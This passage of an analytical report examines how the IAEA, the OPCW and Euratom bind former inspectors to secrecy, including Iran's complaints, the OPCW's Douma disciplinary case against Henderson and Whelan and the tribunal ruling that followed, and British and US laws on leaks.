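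The fourth concern is about current and former staff. The letter names one person, Olli Heinonen, a former Deputy Director General who headed the agency's safeguards department. Iran said it had complained about him repeatedly, and it asked for a prompt investigation. The letter mentions an earlier communication of December 2020 but does not identify any statement by Heinonen or any secret he revealed. From the letter alone, it is unclear whether he had disclosed confidential information or had only drawn conclusions that Iran disliked.

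Iran also wanted to know whether former officials could still get into GovAtom. Regulation 1.06 covers information that people know "by reason of their official position", so it would probably not apply to a former official who read a new report through a diplomat's account. The agency would then have to take the matter up with the member state whose diplomat shared the account.

The agency circulated the letter to its members at Iran's request and took no position on the accusations in its short cover note. One of Iran's 13 proposals was for a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's, which would monitor secrecy, settle disputes and recommend improvements. A state with a complaint could take it to such a body, although the OPCW's commission cannot make binding decisions.

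Iran had a weaker right than most states to insist on a breach procedure, because it was applying its Additional Protocol voluntarily at the time of the letter. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025.

Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, a state that has stopped trusting an inspector can object at any time after designation, and the agency must then propose someone else. The Additional Protocol requires the Director General to tell the state immediately when he withdraws an inspector's designation at its request. Neither text requires the state to give reasons, so it does not have to prove a leak. If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. It is arguable whether removing several experienced inspectors at once counts as "repeatedly" refusing them.

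Withdrawing an inspector's designation protects a state only against what the inspector might learn on future visits. The inspector still knows what they learned on earlier visits, and withdrawal can't be used against former inspectors because they no longer hold a designation.

More recently, some observers have linked the agency's official reports to military attacks. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy coordination at the IAEA. Rauf noted that the agency issued a report on 31 May 2025, shortly before an attack on Iran in June, and that another report and attack came close together in early 2026. He said observers may infer that the reports were the basis for the attacks, but he called that inference inaccurate. A stricter secrecy duty on inspectors would not settle this argument, because the agency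 is entitled to give the Board the information it needs.

### Former officials who comment in public

Staff regulation 1.05 requires serving officials to avoid public statements that reflect badly on their impartiality, but unlike regulation 1.06, it has no sentence extending the duty past their departure. Former officials can criticise the agency or a government as freely as anyone else, as long as they do not use unpublished official information.

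Rauf's interview is a fair example of what this allows. He told Gevorgyan that the agency had come to rely to some extent on intelligence from certain states, which asked it not to show the material to the country they accused. He thought this had helped to politicise inspections. He also described a perception that an earlier Director General was close to the United States. Most of this is opinion or institutional history. The remark about intelligence comes closer to a breach, since he may have learned of the practice in office, in which case he was free to mention it only if it was already public. He did not say which state had supplied any particular tip or reveal anything about the inside of a plant.

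For example, a former inspector might appear on television to discuss an enrichment plant she visited for years. She may explain how inspectors take samples, if the agency has published its methods. She may also take the uranium stock from a public report and estimate how long it would take to enrich it further, because that requires expertise but no secrets. But she may not say that the main hall has room for twice as many machines as the report lists, because she knows that only from her visits.

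The rule is harder to apply to leaked reports. If a newspaper prints a confidential figure and a former inspector says it looks plausible, she may only be judging it as any physicist would. If she helped to produce the figure and says it is right, she adds an insider's confirmation that the leak lacked. Regulation 1.06 does not define when information "has been made public", so she could argue that the newspaper had already made the figure public. Iran would presumably disagree, since it wanted the agency to mark every report on its programme as confidential.

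The regulation also bans publishing anything "based" on unpublished information, even if the text contains no secret fact. A former inspector might write, without giving her reasons, that she is confident a country has no second, hidden plant. If her confidence comes from files she read at the agency, she has broken the regulation. An outsider could hardly prove the breach, because the same sentence would be harmless if she had reached her view from satellite photographs.

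A former inspector could ask the Director General for written approval before commenting publicly. The regulation sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for a reply, and a Director General may find it easier to approve a friendly article than a critical one. If she is due on a broadcast that evening, she will probably have to decide for herself what she can say.

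## What happened when the OPCW punished two former inspectors?

In February 2020 the OPCW found that two former inspectors had seriously breached its confidentiality rules over an investigation at Douma, near Damascus. It censured both. One, Brendan Whelan, appealed, and nearly six years later an administrative tribunal set his punishment aside because the OPCW had denied him due process.

The official account is the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls the men Inspector A and Inspector B to protect their identities, though both names are public. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, an article that defends both men, identifies Inspector A as Ian Henderson, a South African engineer. Inspector B is Whelan, an organic chemist who has written about the case himself. Most other accounts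 come from people with firm views on whether the attack at Douma was real, and they often fail to separate that question from the breach of secrecy.

### Two inspectors who disagreed with the findings

Dozens of people died at Douma on 7 April 2018. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not by whom. Whelan belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for field work. Henderson was serving at the command post and, according to the OPCW, helped the mission without being a member of it. He took measurements at one site and helped to process two gas cylinders from the scene.

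The mission's final report, of 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. In 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is highly critical of both inspectors.

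Henderson thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. Whelan objected that the final report did not mention the opinion of German toxicologists, who he said had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths.

The OPCW replies that both men had seen only part of the evidence. It did most of its analysis in the last seven months of the investigation, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped helping. It adds that Whelan confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report published in the summer of 2018.

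### The leak and the investigation

On or about 13 May 2019, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics, published a summary of Henderson's assessment on its website. The group presented it as evidence that France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW's leadership, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019). Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from its headquarters, al-bab reports. His contract was already about to end.

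OPCW managers had already told Henderson to hand his assessment to the new team that would investigate who was responsible for the attack. They thought the assessment bore on that question, which was outside the mission's mandate. Director-General Fernando Arias said he authorised an investigation when further evidence appeared that someone had shared the document "outside this framework", as SABC News quoted him.

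That investigation opened in July 2019, after both men had left the OPCW. Whelan left at the end of August 2018 and Henderson in May 2019, the month of the leak. The OPCW could therefore have threatened Henderson with dismissal for at most a few weeks after the leak.

The OPCW (2020) told member states at a briefing that its Deputy Director-General led the investigation with two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and outsiders. They recorded the formal interviews when witnesses agreed, searched email records and had a USB drive analysed.

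Henderson and Whelan both refused to give evidence. The OPCW offered to pay for them to come to The Hague to read and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not reply. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures. According to al-bab, he responded with a series of questions and demands about procedure and the scope of the inquiry. The OPCW report states that each man had a duty to cooperate, but it cites no rule extending that duty to former staff, and the investigators could not make anyone attend.

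### Who told what to whom

The public argument has mostly been about the website. The OPCW's findings of breach concern other disclosures, some of them to its own employees.

| Person | What was disclosed | To whom | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson | Files on a USB drive, some Highly Protected, and other documents | Two university professors | During service | Breach |
| Henderson | His assessment | At least seven OPCW staff with no need to know | During service | Breach |
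| Whelan | Highly Protected information about Douma | OPCW staff, some with no need to know | After service | Breach |
| Either man | Henderson's assessment | The Working Group's website | Henderson's last month; after Whelan had left | Not enough evidence |

According to the case against Henderson, he approached companies in July 2018 about a study of the cylinders without permission, and the mission's team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He nevertheless worked with the professors from August and led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. In September he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction, and he promised to give the university only open-source material. He then met the professors abroad twice while on leave and gave them the USB drive. The analysis found documents and images on it that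 were Highly Protected when he handed it over. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account.

In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW asked 11 questions, including why consulting professors was a breach when the OPCW had itself consulted three outside engineering experts. The OPCW replied that June that it had authorised its own consultation and put safeguards in place, whereas Henderson had no authority to share the files and had not protected them. This is consistent with the Policy, under which an expert may see confidential material only if the organisation has decided to show it to him. That rule also means that a dissenting inspector cannot get a second opinion on such material without the consent of the managers he disagrees with.

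All the breaches that the OPCW found against Henderson took place while he worked there, so they test the post-service duty only indirectly. Whelan's are a better test because he continued to approach OPCW staff after he left to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma. The investigators also found that he knew of Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson completed it more than five months after Whelan left. A month before the leak, Whelan had pointed a staff member to an article criticising the final report, published on the same website. In August 2019, a year after leaving, he was still asking staff to support his challenge to the report.

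The published report is much vaguer about Whelan than about Henderson. It does not date any conversation in which he disclosed a secret, describe what he disclosed, or count the unauthorised people who heard it. Some vagueness is unavoidable when the information is still classified. But the suspicious circumstances, such as his early knowledge of the assessment, show only that somebody told Whelan something, not that he told anybody else.

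Both men's silence probably made it harder for the investigators to find out who sent the assessment to the website. Henderson admitted distributing it but would not name the recipients. He told officials that he was surprised and happy that it had been published. At least seven colleagues had seen the assessment and the professors had seen drafts, so there were many possible sources. Syria asked whether the leaker still worked at the OPCW, and the OPCW replied without answering the question.

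The OPCW report also describes the secrecy agreement that both men had signed, which was still in force for them in 2019. The agreement prohibits "using, disclosing, or disseminating" confidential information without the Director-General's permission. Regulation 1.6 bans use only for private advantage, but the agreement, as the report describes it, has no such limit. A chemist who uses confidential information to steer her new employer away from a bad design, without revealing it, may therefore be in breach of the agreement if she does so within five years of leaving. The OPCW did not have to argue this point because it accused both men of disclosure.

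### Light penalties for serious breaches

The OPCW censured both men and barred Whelan from future employment, for life by his own account.

A bar on re-employment meant more here than it usually does, because the OPCW had rehired both men before and might conceivably have done so again. Henderson worked there from 1997 to 2005 and returned in 2016, and Whelan worked there from 1998 to 2011 and returned in 2015. Both came back at a lower level than they had previously reached, and each served well over seven years in total.

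The report called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and "serious", but it did not propose a prosecution. Its remedies were aimed at current staff: compulsory confidentiality training, a yearly statement from each staff member, and a review comparing the OPCW's rules with those of six other organisations.

The reasons it gave for calling the breaches serious are weak in Whelan's case. It relied on others having used Henderson's assessment to attack the OPCW's competence and credibility. That harm came from the document's publication, which the investigators could not trace to either man, and Whelan had not written the document. The disclosures they did attribute to him were to people who worked for the OPCW. One can still argue that discussing Highly Protected information after leaving is serious whoever is listening, but that is a different argument from one based on the harm caused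 by publication.

### Why Whelan won

Whelan took his case to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal in Geneva. Its ruling shows that a punished former official can get a hearing there, although the OPCW's own rules leave this uncertain.

Writers on opposite sides agree about the result. Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's decisions of 2020 and 2022 and ordered it to pay €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. The 2022 decision was presumably the OPCW's rejection of an internal appeal. al-bab gives the same figure for damages and adds that Whelan had originally sought €350,000. The judgment seems to date from around the end of 2025, but it attracted almost no attention until Whelan published an article about it on 30 April 2026.

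According to Almassian, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges. Whelan writes that in August 2019 the OPCW told him he was a suspect in the leak of the engineering assessment to the internet. Six months later the investigators said they could not prove that either man was responsible for the leak, though they cleared neither, and they found Whelan in breach for what he had told staff. If nobody had clearly told him of this second accusation, he had been defending himself against the wrong charge, which could explain the tribunal's finding. Whelan still says he was punished for supposedly contributing to the leak, but the published report did not find that he had.

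The OPCW offered Whelan the chance to read the draft report, but a draft comes too late to serve as notice of a charge, because by then the investigators have interviewed their witnesses and formed a view. Whelan's refusal to read it does give the OPCW some defence, since an accused person who stays away can hardly complain that nobody heard his side. But his questions about the scope of the inquiry, which looked like obstruction in 2020, look more reasonable in light of the ruling.

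The IMF Administrative Tribunal (2025) took a similar view when a retired employee of the International Monetary Fund complained about an entry ban placed on his or her access badge. The IMF had no specific rule on the subject, but the tribunal held that former staff, like current staff, have basic rights to due process in their dealings with the organisation, including a right to be heard. The ruling does not bind the ILO's tribunal, but both cases support the view that an organisation must treat former staff fairly when it punishes them, even where its rules do not cover the matter. This matters particularly at the OPCW, where the Director-General need not consult a disciplinary committee about former staff.

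The ruling did not decide what happened at Douma or, on the available accounts, whether Whelan had kept his promise of secrecy. According to al-bab, the tribunal appears to have called for the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report because of flaws in the disciplinary procedure, not because of any error in the conclusions. The report was still on the OPCW's website when al-bab's article appeared in 2026. Whelan claims that the case confirmed his allegations about Douma, but his claim rests on documents that the OPCW submitted in its defence, not on any reported finding by the judges.

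Since the Policy sets no deadline for penalties, the OPCW might be able to charge Whelan again with proper notice, unless the judgment rules that out. But it would gain little, because the most it could realistically achieve is another censure and another bar on a job he is unlikely to seek. Witnesses would also have to recall conversations from 2018 and 2019, and his secrecy agreement ran out in 2023.

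Penalties for disclosure can survive an appeal. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1566* (2025) upheld the UN's decision to end the employment of a man who had headed one of its investment teams, partly because he had disclosed confidential information to the media. Because he was still employed, the UN could impose a far heavier sanction than any the OPCW could impose on Whelan, who had already left.

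### Secrecy and dissent

The OPCW has good reasons to keep an investigation like this one confidential. Witnesses to a chemical attack may be in danger if their names become public, and the mission kept its outside experts anonymous so that nobody could pressure them. If each inspector could decide which files to show to outsiders, the organisation could not promise to protect anyone.

Syria, whose territory the inspectors had visited, did not complain about the leak. It wanted to know why the OPCW had not dealt with the contents of the leaked documents. Syria had an interest in the answer because its forces were under suspicion. In this case the secrecy rules protected witnesses, experts and the OPCW's deliberations much more than the inspected state.

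The inspectors' supporters argue that the OPCW used the same rules to avoid arguing about evidence. In a speech to Arias published by the Courage Foundation, which campaigned for the inspectors, the speaker conceded that confidentiality and transparency can coexist but warned against using confidentiality as "a smoke screen for irregular behaviour".

Whelan's treatment gives this argument some support. By his account, he first wrote to Director-General Arias in March 2019 about his concerns with the final report, and in April he offered to fly to the Netherlands for a meeting. Arias's chief of cabinet suggested that he write again. Arias replied on 7 June with a letter that, as Whelan quotes it, reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two officials who had been with him when the mission consulted the German toxicologists, asking for help in raising the matter. They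 passed the email on, and the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were not to engage with Whelan.

*'Highly Protected'*, an article by Mate that is sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW later counted his letters to Arias against him. It quotes a submission to the tribunal in which the OPCW complained that the letters contained detailed information from the toxicologists, which was Highly Protected and did not appear in the final report. The complaint seems strange, because Arias was the head of the OPCW. Its most plausible basis is that Whelan no longer had authority to hold the information or to put it in a letter, which would break the handling rules even if Arias was entitled to read it. Even so, a rule applied in this way leaves a former inspector no safe way to report a specific concern, since a general account is easy to dismiss and a detailed one is a breach.

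The words Mate quotes from the OPCW's submission confirm that the final report omitted the toxicologists' information and that the information was classified, but they don't explain why the OPCW left it out. Mate treats the submission as an admission that the OPCW buried critical evidence. According to his article, the OPCW's 2023 report relied on a different toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Mate disputes that opinion. Only people free to compare the two opinions could settle the scientific disagreement, and the confidentiality investigation was not designed for that.

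When Arias briefed member states in February 2020, he nevertheless combined the question of whether the inspectors had breached confidentiality with the question of whether they were right about Douma. He said that they were "not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he called their conclusions wrong. He could cite the mission's final report for that, but not the confidentiality investigation, which the OPCW had told Syria was not meant to assess the content of the information. The OPCW could find a breach without showing that the inspectors were wrong. By criticising their conclusions at the same briefing, Arias made it easier for critics to claim that the OPCW had punished them for their opinions.

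Both men also spoke to people outside the organisation. In October 2019 an anonymous former official called "Alex" presented evidence to a panel in Brussels arranged by the Courage Foundation, and WikiLeaks published ten documents over the following months. al-bab identifies Alex as Whelan and calls the presentation an apparently flagrant breach. Henderson told members of the UN Security Council in a statement that three American officials had briefed the Douma team in July 2018 on their own findings. If the OPCW had not made that meeting public, he was disclosing unpublished official information.

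These public appearances are the clearest examples in the case of former officials speaking after they left, yet the OPCW's published findings of breach include neither. It did discipline Whelan for private conversations with its own staff. The OPCW may have lacked proof of who Alex was, or wanted to limit the inquiry to the leak that started it. It may also have seen that punishing a statement to the Security Council would look like punishing criticism.

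Going public did not bring the debate that the inspectors' supporters wanted. They gathered signatures from prominent people, including Noam Chomsky and Oliver Stone, for an open letter to member states. Al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* recounts that when Syria then proposed an open discussion of Douma, only six other countries supported it: Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua.

A former official who breaks secrecy to expose what he sees as wrongdoing should not expect much more from the ILO's tribunal than a fair procedure. Whelan won his case, but the tribunal is not reported to have ruled that his reasons justified the disclosures. In another recent case, the tribunal ruled against Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization official who complained of retaliation after the WHO withdrew a report within a day of publishing it. The WHO's own appeal board had thought he was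 most likely entitled to whistleblower protection. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises the tribunal for failing to recognise him as a whistleblower.

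## Can a court punish a former official who has gone home?

A court can punish a former official only if four conditions are met. National law must make it an offence to disclose the organisation's secrets. The court must have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over that person and that act. The organisation must waive any immunity that still applies. And a government must be willing to prosecute. The OPCW's report on Henderson and Whelan proposed no prosecution, so their case did not test these conditions.

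Suppose the chemist who inspected foreign plants and then joined a state-owned manufacturer describes one of those plants to her own ministry of industry. Immunity is unlikely to protect her, since she no longer has official functions. Three states might have an interest in trying her. The inspected state has lost a secret, but she no longer goes there. The Netherlands hosts the OPCW, but she spoke to the ministry in another country. Her home state could easily arrest her, but its own ministry received the information. The other two states could request her extradition, but her home state might refuse to hand over a citizen, particularly if what she did is not a crime under its own law.

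### What the chemical weapons treaty leaves to its members

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept in principle that an inspector responsible for a serious leak should face trial. According to the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, the convention "presumes that jurisdiction should apply" once the Director-General has waived immunity. The Director-General or a state harmed by the leak can then ask for proceedings.

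However, the Policy does not oblige any state to create an offence. It expressly does not prescribe how states handle jurisdiction or compensation internally. Its firmest wording is that states "shall take appropriate legal action, to the extent possible" after a waiver. If a state's criminal law does not cover OPCW secrets, its prosecutors can truthfully say that no action is possible.

If a company "derived particular advantage" from a breach, the state with jurisdiction over it may have to take legal action against the company too. In the chemist's case, the company is the state-owned manufacturer, so her home state would be acting against a company it owns.

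If a former inspector moves to a state outside the convention, the Director-General can ask the Executive Council or the Conference for permission to consult that state. The aim is to encourage the state to act, because the OPCW has no treaty right to demand anything from it.

In 1995 the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW left open the question of "concurrent jurisdiction", where more than one state can try the same person. For example, both the inspected state and the home state might have jurisdiction over the chemist. If the home state tried the chemist first and imposed a token fine, the inspected state's own rules against trying a person twice might prevent a second trial. The Policy has no rule on which state should go first. It provides only for confidential consultations about which jurisdiction might apply.

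The commission's expert group had little time. It put the general principle into the draft Policy, left the practical details for later, and suggested that individual states could agree specific measures with the OPCW.

The 2017 text still mentions bilateral agreements, and its passage on former staff in states outside the convention repeats the 1995 draft word for word. But the members did revise the penalties that the OPCW can impose itself. Under the draft, former staff could lose pension rights or other entitlements, and the current text adds censure and a bar on re-employment. States find it easier to agree on how an organisation may penalise its former employees than to agree on a duty to prosecute their own citizens.

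Negotiators drafting a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention a few years later did no better on this point. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft as it stood early that year. Staff would have signed secrecy agreements lasting "for an unlimited period" after they left, which would have avoided the doubt that the OPCW's five-year term creates. But states would only have had to cooperate "to the extent possible" and in accordance with their own laws.

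The draft proposed a stronger rule for observers, whom a state could send to watch an investigation it had requested in another country. The state would have become responsible for protecting any confidential information its observer acquired, and the observer would have remained personally responsible too. The passage was still in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it, and it did not cover the organisation's own staff. A similar rule for former inspectors would give their home state its own duty to protect the confidential information they knew.

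### Euratom's duty to prosecute

Euratom, the European nuclear community, has a much stronger rule. Article 194 of its founding treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) binds officials, other staff and committee members to secrecy. It also binds anyone else, such as a contractor's engineer, who learns protected information through public or private dealings with Euratom's institutions, installations or Joint Undertakings (joint projects under the treaty). The duty continues "even after such duties or relations have ceased" and covers knowledge as well as documents and objects.

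Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own secrecy rules, "both as to merits and jurisdiction". In other words, it applies its own law both to decide whether the person committed an offence and to decide whether its courts can hear the case. Euratom therefore does not need a criminal court or a criminal code. (In some countries, parliament may still have to pass a law before a judge will convict anyone on the strength of a treaty.)

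The article also requires the home state to prosecute any offender within its jurisdiction if the Commission or any member state concerned asks it to.

Suppose a Spanish engineer works at a Euratom installation in Germany and learns facts that Germany has classified. She retires to Seville and describes them to a journalist. Germany can ask Spain to prosecute her instead of seeking her extradition. Spain, where the police can find her, must then prosecute and treat the leak as a breach of its own secrecy rules.

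Her punishment would depend on Spanish law. Member states can prosecute a breach under their laws on state security or on professional secrets, which may carry very different sentences. To reduce such differences, the treaty requires states to send the Commission their rules on classification and secrecy, and to help build a more uniform security system over time. Each installation follows the rules of the country where it is located, so staff of different nationalities at the same site work under one set of rules.

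Article 194 covers only information that a state or a Euratom institution has placed under a security system, so an unclassified working method falls outside it even if a competitor would pay for it. The article requires people to keep information secret but has no rule about using it, so an engineer who uses the information in a new job without telling anyone is probably not in breach. The IAEA's staff regulation is slightly stricter because it forbids use for private advantage. Article 194 also sets no penalty for a member state that refuses to prosecute.

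### British law

Section 6 of Britain's *Official Secrets Act 1989* covers only information about security, intelligence, defence or international relations that the United Kingdom has given in confidence to another state or an international organisation. A British company's manufacturing recipe would probably not qualify, even if the government had passed it to the OPCW. A secret that inspectors learned at a German factory would not qualify either, because the United Kingdom did not supply it.

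Section 6 would usually not apply to an inspector who leaks British information anyway. It covers someone who has the information because another person disclosed it without authority, but an inspector who read a British document as part of her job had authority to see it. If she gives it to a journalist, the journalist may commit an offence by publishing it. The prosecution would have to show that publication was damaging, and that the journalist knew, or had good reason to believe, that it would be damaging and that the information came from such a leak.

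Section 6 also allows any member of an international organisation to authorise a disclosure. If the United Kingdom gave information to the OPCW in confidence, another member state could make it lawful to pass that information on. The section is therefore a weak safeguard in an organisation whose members may distrust one another.

Section 3 of the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 also covers confidential information obtained from another state or an international organisation. The fact that the information is confidential may be enough to show that disclosing it would be damaging. But the section binds only present and former Crown servants, such as civil servants and soldiers, and government contractors. A British diplomat who reads a confidential OPCW report at work must keep it secret after retiring, but the inspector who wrote the report normally has no such duty under the Act.

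The Secretary of State can extend the Act to people working under an international agreement by certifying the agreement, provided another state or an international organisation is a party to it. Anyone employed to provide goods or services under the agreement then counts as a government contractor. For this purpose, the organisation may have private members or be commercial. It is doubtful whether an OPCW inspector provides services in this sense. Researchers at a joint laboratory might fit the definition better if the Secretary of State certified the laboratory's founding agreement.

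The Act's main offences apply to a British citizen even if he makes the disclosure abroad. But the Act would not normally apply to a German citizen who disclosed a British secret in Berlin, unless he was a Crown servant.

Even when the Act applies, a prosecution is unlikely. In England and Wales, prosecuting most offences under the Act requires the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older UK Parliament briefing, put prosecutions under the Act at fewer than one a year. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

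### American law

The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it a crime for a present or former US official to wilfully disclose confidential business information, knowing that the law forbids it. The offence, which is in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, carries up to five years in prison, and the court can also order the forfeiture of property. A final subsection applies the whole section to "employees of the Technical Secretariat", who are the OPCW's staff.

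That subsection does not mention former employees. A prosecutor could argue that it applies every rule in the section to OPCW staff, including the one that binds US officials after they leave. The defence could reply that Congress wrote "former" where it meant to include former officials, and that judges should not extend a criminal offence by implication.

The offence protects only American business secrets, meaning those obtained from a US person, through the US government or during an inspection on US territory. They include plant designs and operating methods. An American inspector who comes home and describes a Chinese factory to the State Department does not commit this offence. A Chinese inspector might commit it by returning to Beijing and describing an American factory, but an American court could not imprison him unless he came into US custody.

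The American law also provides remedies that do not depend on catching the inspector. A separate section lets a company sue the US government if an OPCW official takes its property without just compensation, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice before suing, and during that year the government has to seek redress through diplomacy and other means.

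If the case goes to court, the company must first produce enough evidence that an OPCW official disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. Among other things, the court considers the value of the information and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This makes it easier for a company to bring a case when a competitor's process suddenly improves and the exact cause is unknown.

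An American company may therefore recover from its own government a loss that the OPCW refuses to cover. By contrast, section 103 of Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* is headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc." A company's ability to recover a loss thus depends partly on where it was inspected.

When the US government has to pay for an inspector's actions, American law allows it to seek the money from others. If the inspector acted for his home state and that state refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that state in Washington. The law also imposes sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, including a freeze on assets within US jurisdiction and a ban on loans from American banks. The same sanctions apply to foreign companies that knowingly helped, encouraged or induced the inspector to disclose the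 secret.

A foreign government that does the same faces sanctions for at least five years, including the loss of American arms sales and most economic aid. But the President can waive the sanctions on national security grounds, and the government can have them suspended by paying full compensation. The sanctions also require proof that the government encouraged the disclosure. A ministry that listens when a former inspector volunteers information could say that it did not induce him to speak.

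The visa ban expressly covers former OPCW staff. The United States must refuse entry to a foreigner who worked for the OPCW and wilfully disclosed an American business secret without authority. The ban also covers the person's spouse and minor children. It applies only if the leak caused financial loss or damage to a US person and the US government has been found liable for it. A criminal conviction is not required.

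This last condition may keep the ban from applying when the leak happens after the inspector has left the OPCW. The government is liable for the actions of OPCW officers and employees who are carrying out the convention, or appear to be. A retired inspector who sells a secret three years later is doing neither. The company could argue that he took the secret during the inspection, while still an employee, and that the later sale completed the theft. If a court rejected that argument, the US government would not be liable, and the former inspector could still get a visa.

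### Telling only one's own government

These laws are weakest when a former official tells nobody except the home government.

| Law | Former official's disclosure to the home government | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 194 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* | Information under a Euratom security system | Probably an offence, unless the recipient was authorised |
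| *Official Secrets Act 1989* | A foreign plant's secret, told to a British official who needs it for work | No offence |
| U.S. Code, criminal offence | A foreign plant's secret, told to the US government | No offence under this section |
| U.S. Code, visa ban | An American business secret, told to a foreign government | A ban only if there was a loss and the US government was liable |

British law is the clearest. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, anyone who is not a Crown servant, a government contractor or a person under a special security notice can lawfully disclose information to a Crown servant "for the purposes of his functions as such". A former OPCW inspector therefore commits no offence under the Act by briefing a defence official whose job is to study foreign chemical plants, even if the briefing breaks her promise to the OPCW.

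Certifying the organisation's founding agreement would probably make little difference. Once she left, she would no longer be a contractor, so the same exception would seem to apply. Even a serving contractor can disclose information if a Crown servant authorises it, so the government that wants the information can also permit its disclosure.

This exception makes sense in a law designed to protect the British state, since telling a British official a secret in confidence will seldom harm British interests. But an international organisation promises to keep each member state's secrets from the others, and disclosing one to another member's government breaks that promise even if nobody else hears about it.

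Article 194 deals with this better, because it protects information from "any unauthorised person" and makes no exception for the former official's own government. But member states must recognise each other's authorisations of people working in the nuclear field. Spain might argue that its nuclear officials had security clearance, so the retired engineer could tell them what she had learned in Germany.

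The argument goes too far if it means that clearance entitles an official to every secret held by every member. A more natural reading is that states recognise an authorisation only for the information it covers, so Spain cannot authorise access to a German secret merely by clearing a Spanish official. But the article does not make this limit explicit, and Spanish prosecutors would have little reason to argue for the stricter reading against their own ministry.

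Germany can ask for a prosecution only if it learns of the conversation, and neither the engineer nor the official she briefed has much reason to report it. The OPCW also has difficulty learning of breaches, although its Policy requires a state that appears responsible for one to assist the Director-General and take appropriate legal action.

If the home state does nothing, the inspected state may be able to arrest the former official when she travels, provided its criminal law covers what a foreigner says abroad. She can avoid that risk by staying at home or choosing her destinations carefully. Those limits would affect a scientist who attends conferences abroad every year more than one whose new ministry job keeps her in the capital.

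## What happens when the home state is in dispute with the organisation?

A government in dispute with an international organisation may want to know what a returning citizen learned there. The government may protect her from punishment for disclosing it, or punish her for something she did as part of her work there. The treaties behind the OPCW and the IAEA cover some of these situations better than others.

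| What the home state does | What the treaties require of it | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the information | OPCW members must protect what they receive from the organisation; IAEA members must not try to influence staff in their duties | Investigate the former official; change its methods |
| Protects the person | OPCW members must cooperate with investigations "to the extent possible" | Ask for help; impose its own penalties |
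| Punishes the person for having served | Members must respect immunity for official acts | Refuse to waive immunity; at the IAEA, seek a court's opinion |

### An inspector's warning to Washington

Staff may give information to their home government without being asked. In 1980 Roger Richter, an American inspector at the IAEA, sent the US State Department a report warning that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon. The department would say only that officials had read it, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*, a 1981 news agency report.

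Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built reactor on 7 June 1981. Nine days later Richter resigned so that he could testify before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, although he had recently accepted a five-year extension of his contract. The day before Richter appeared, Senator Alan Cranston presented IAEA documents to the committee. JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three* reports that Cranston argued the reactor could have made enough plutonium for up to three bombs a year and that inspectors would probably have missed it.

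The IAEA's Statute gave the agency little basis for a complaint against the United States. Article VII.F, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids staff to disclose confidential information. Members promise to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to "seek to influence" staff in their duties. A government that reads a report its citizen has volunteered can say that it influenced nobody, and no article requires it to return the report. Whether Richter broke the rules depends on whether he passed on confidential facts or only his own opinion of the danger.

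The IAEA disputed Richter's conclusions. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* quoted its Director General, Sigvard Eklund, as saying that secret work at the reactor "would be detected with very high probability". The hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), includes the agency's written comments on Richter's testimony. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, told Pipes (2001), in *Khidhir Hamza Saddam Controlling Middle East*, that cheating at the reactor would have been slow and difficult. If he was right, Richter overstated the risk at that site, and the main danger lay in buildings that inspectors never entered.

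### Iraq's own inspector

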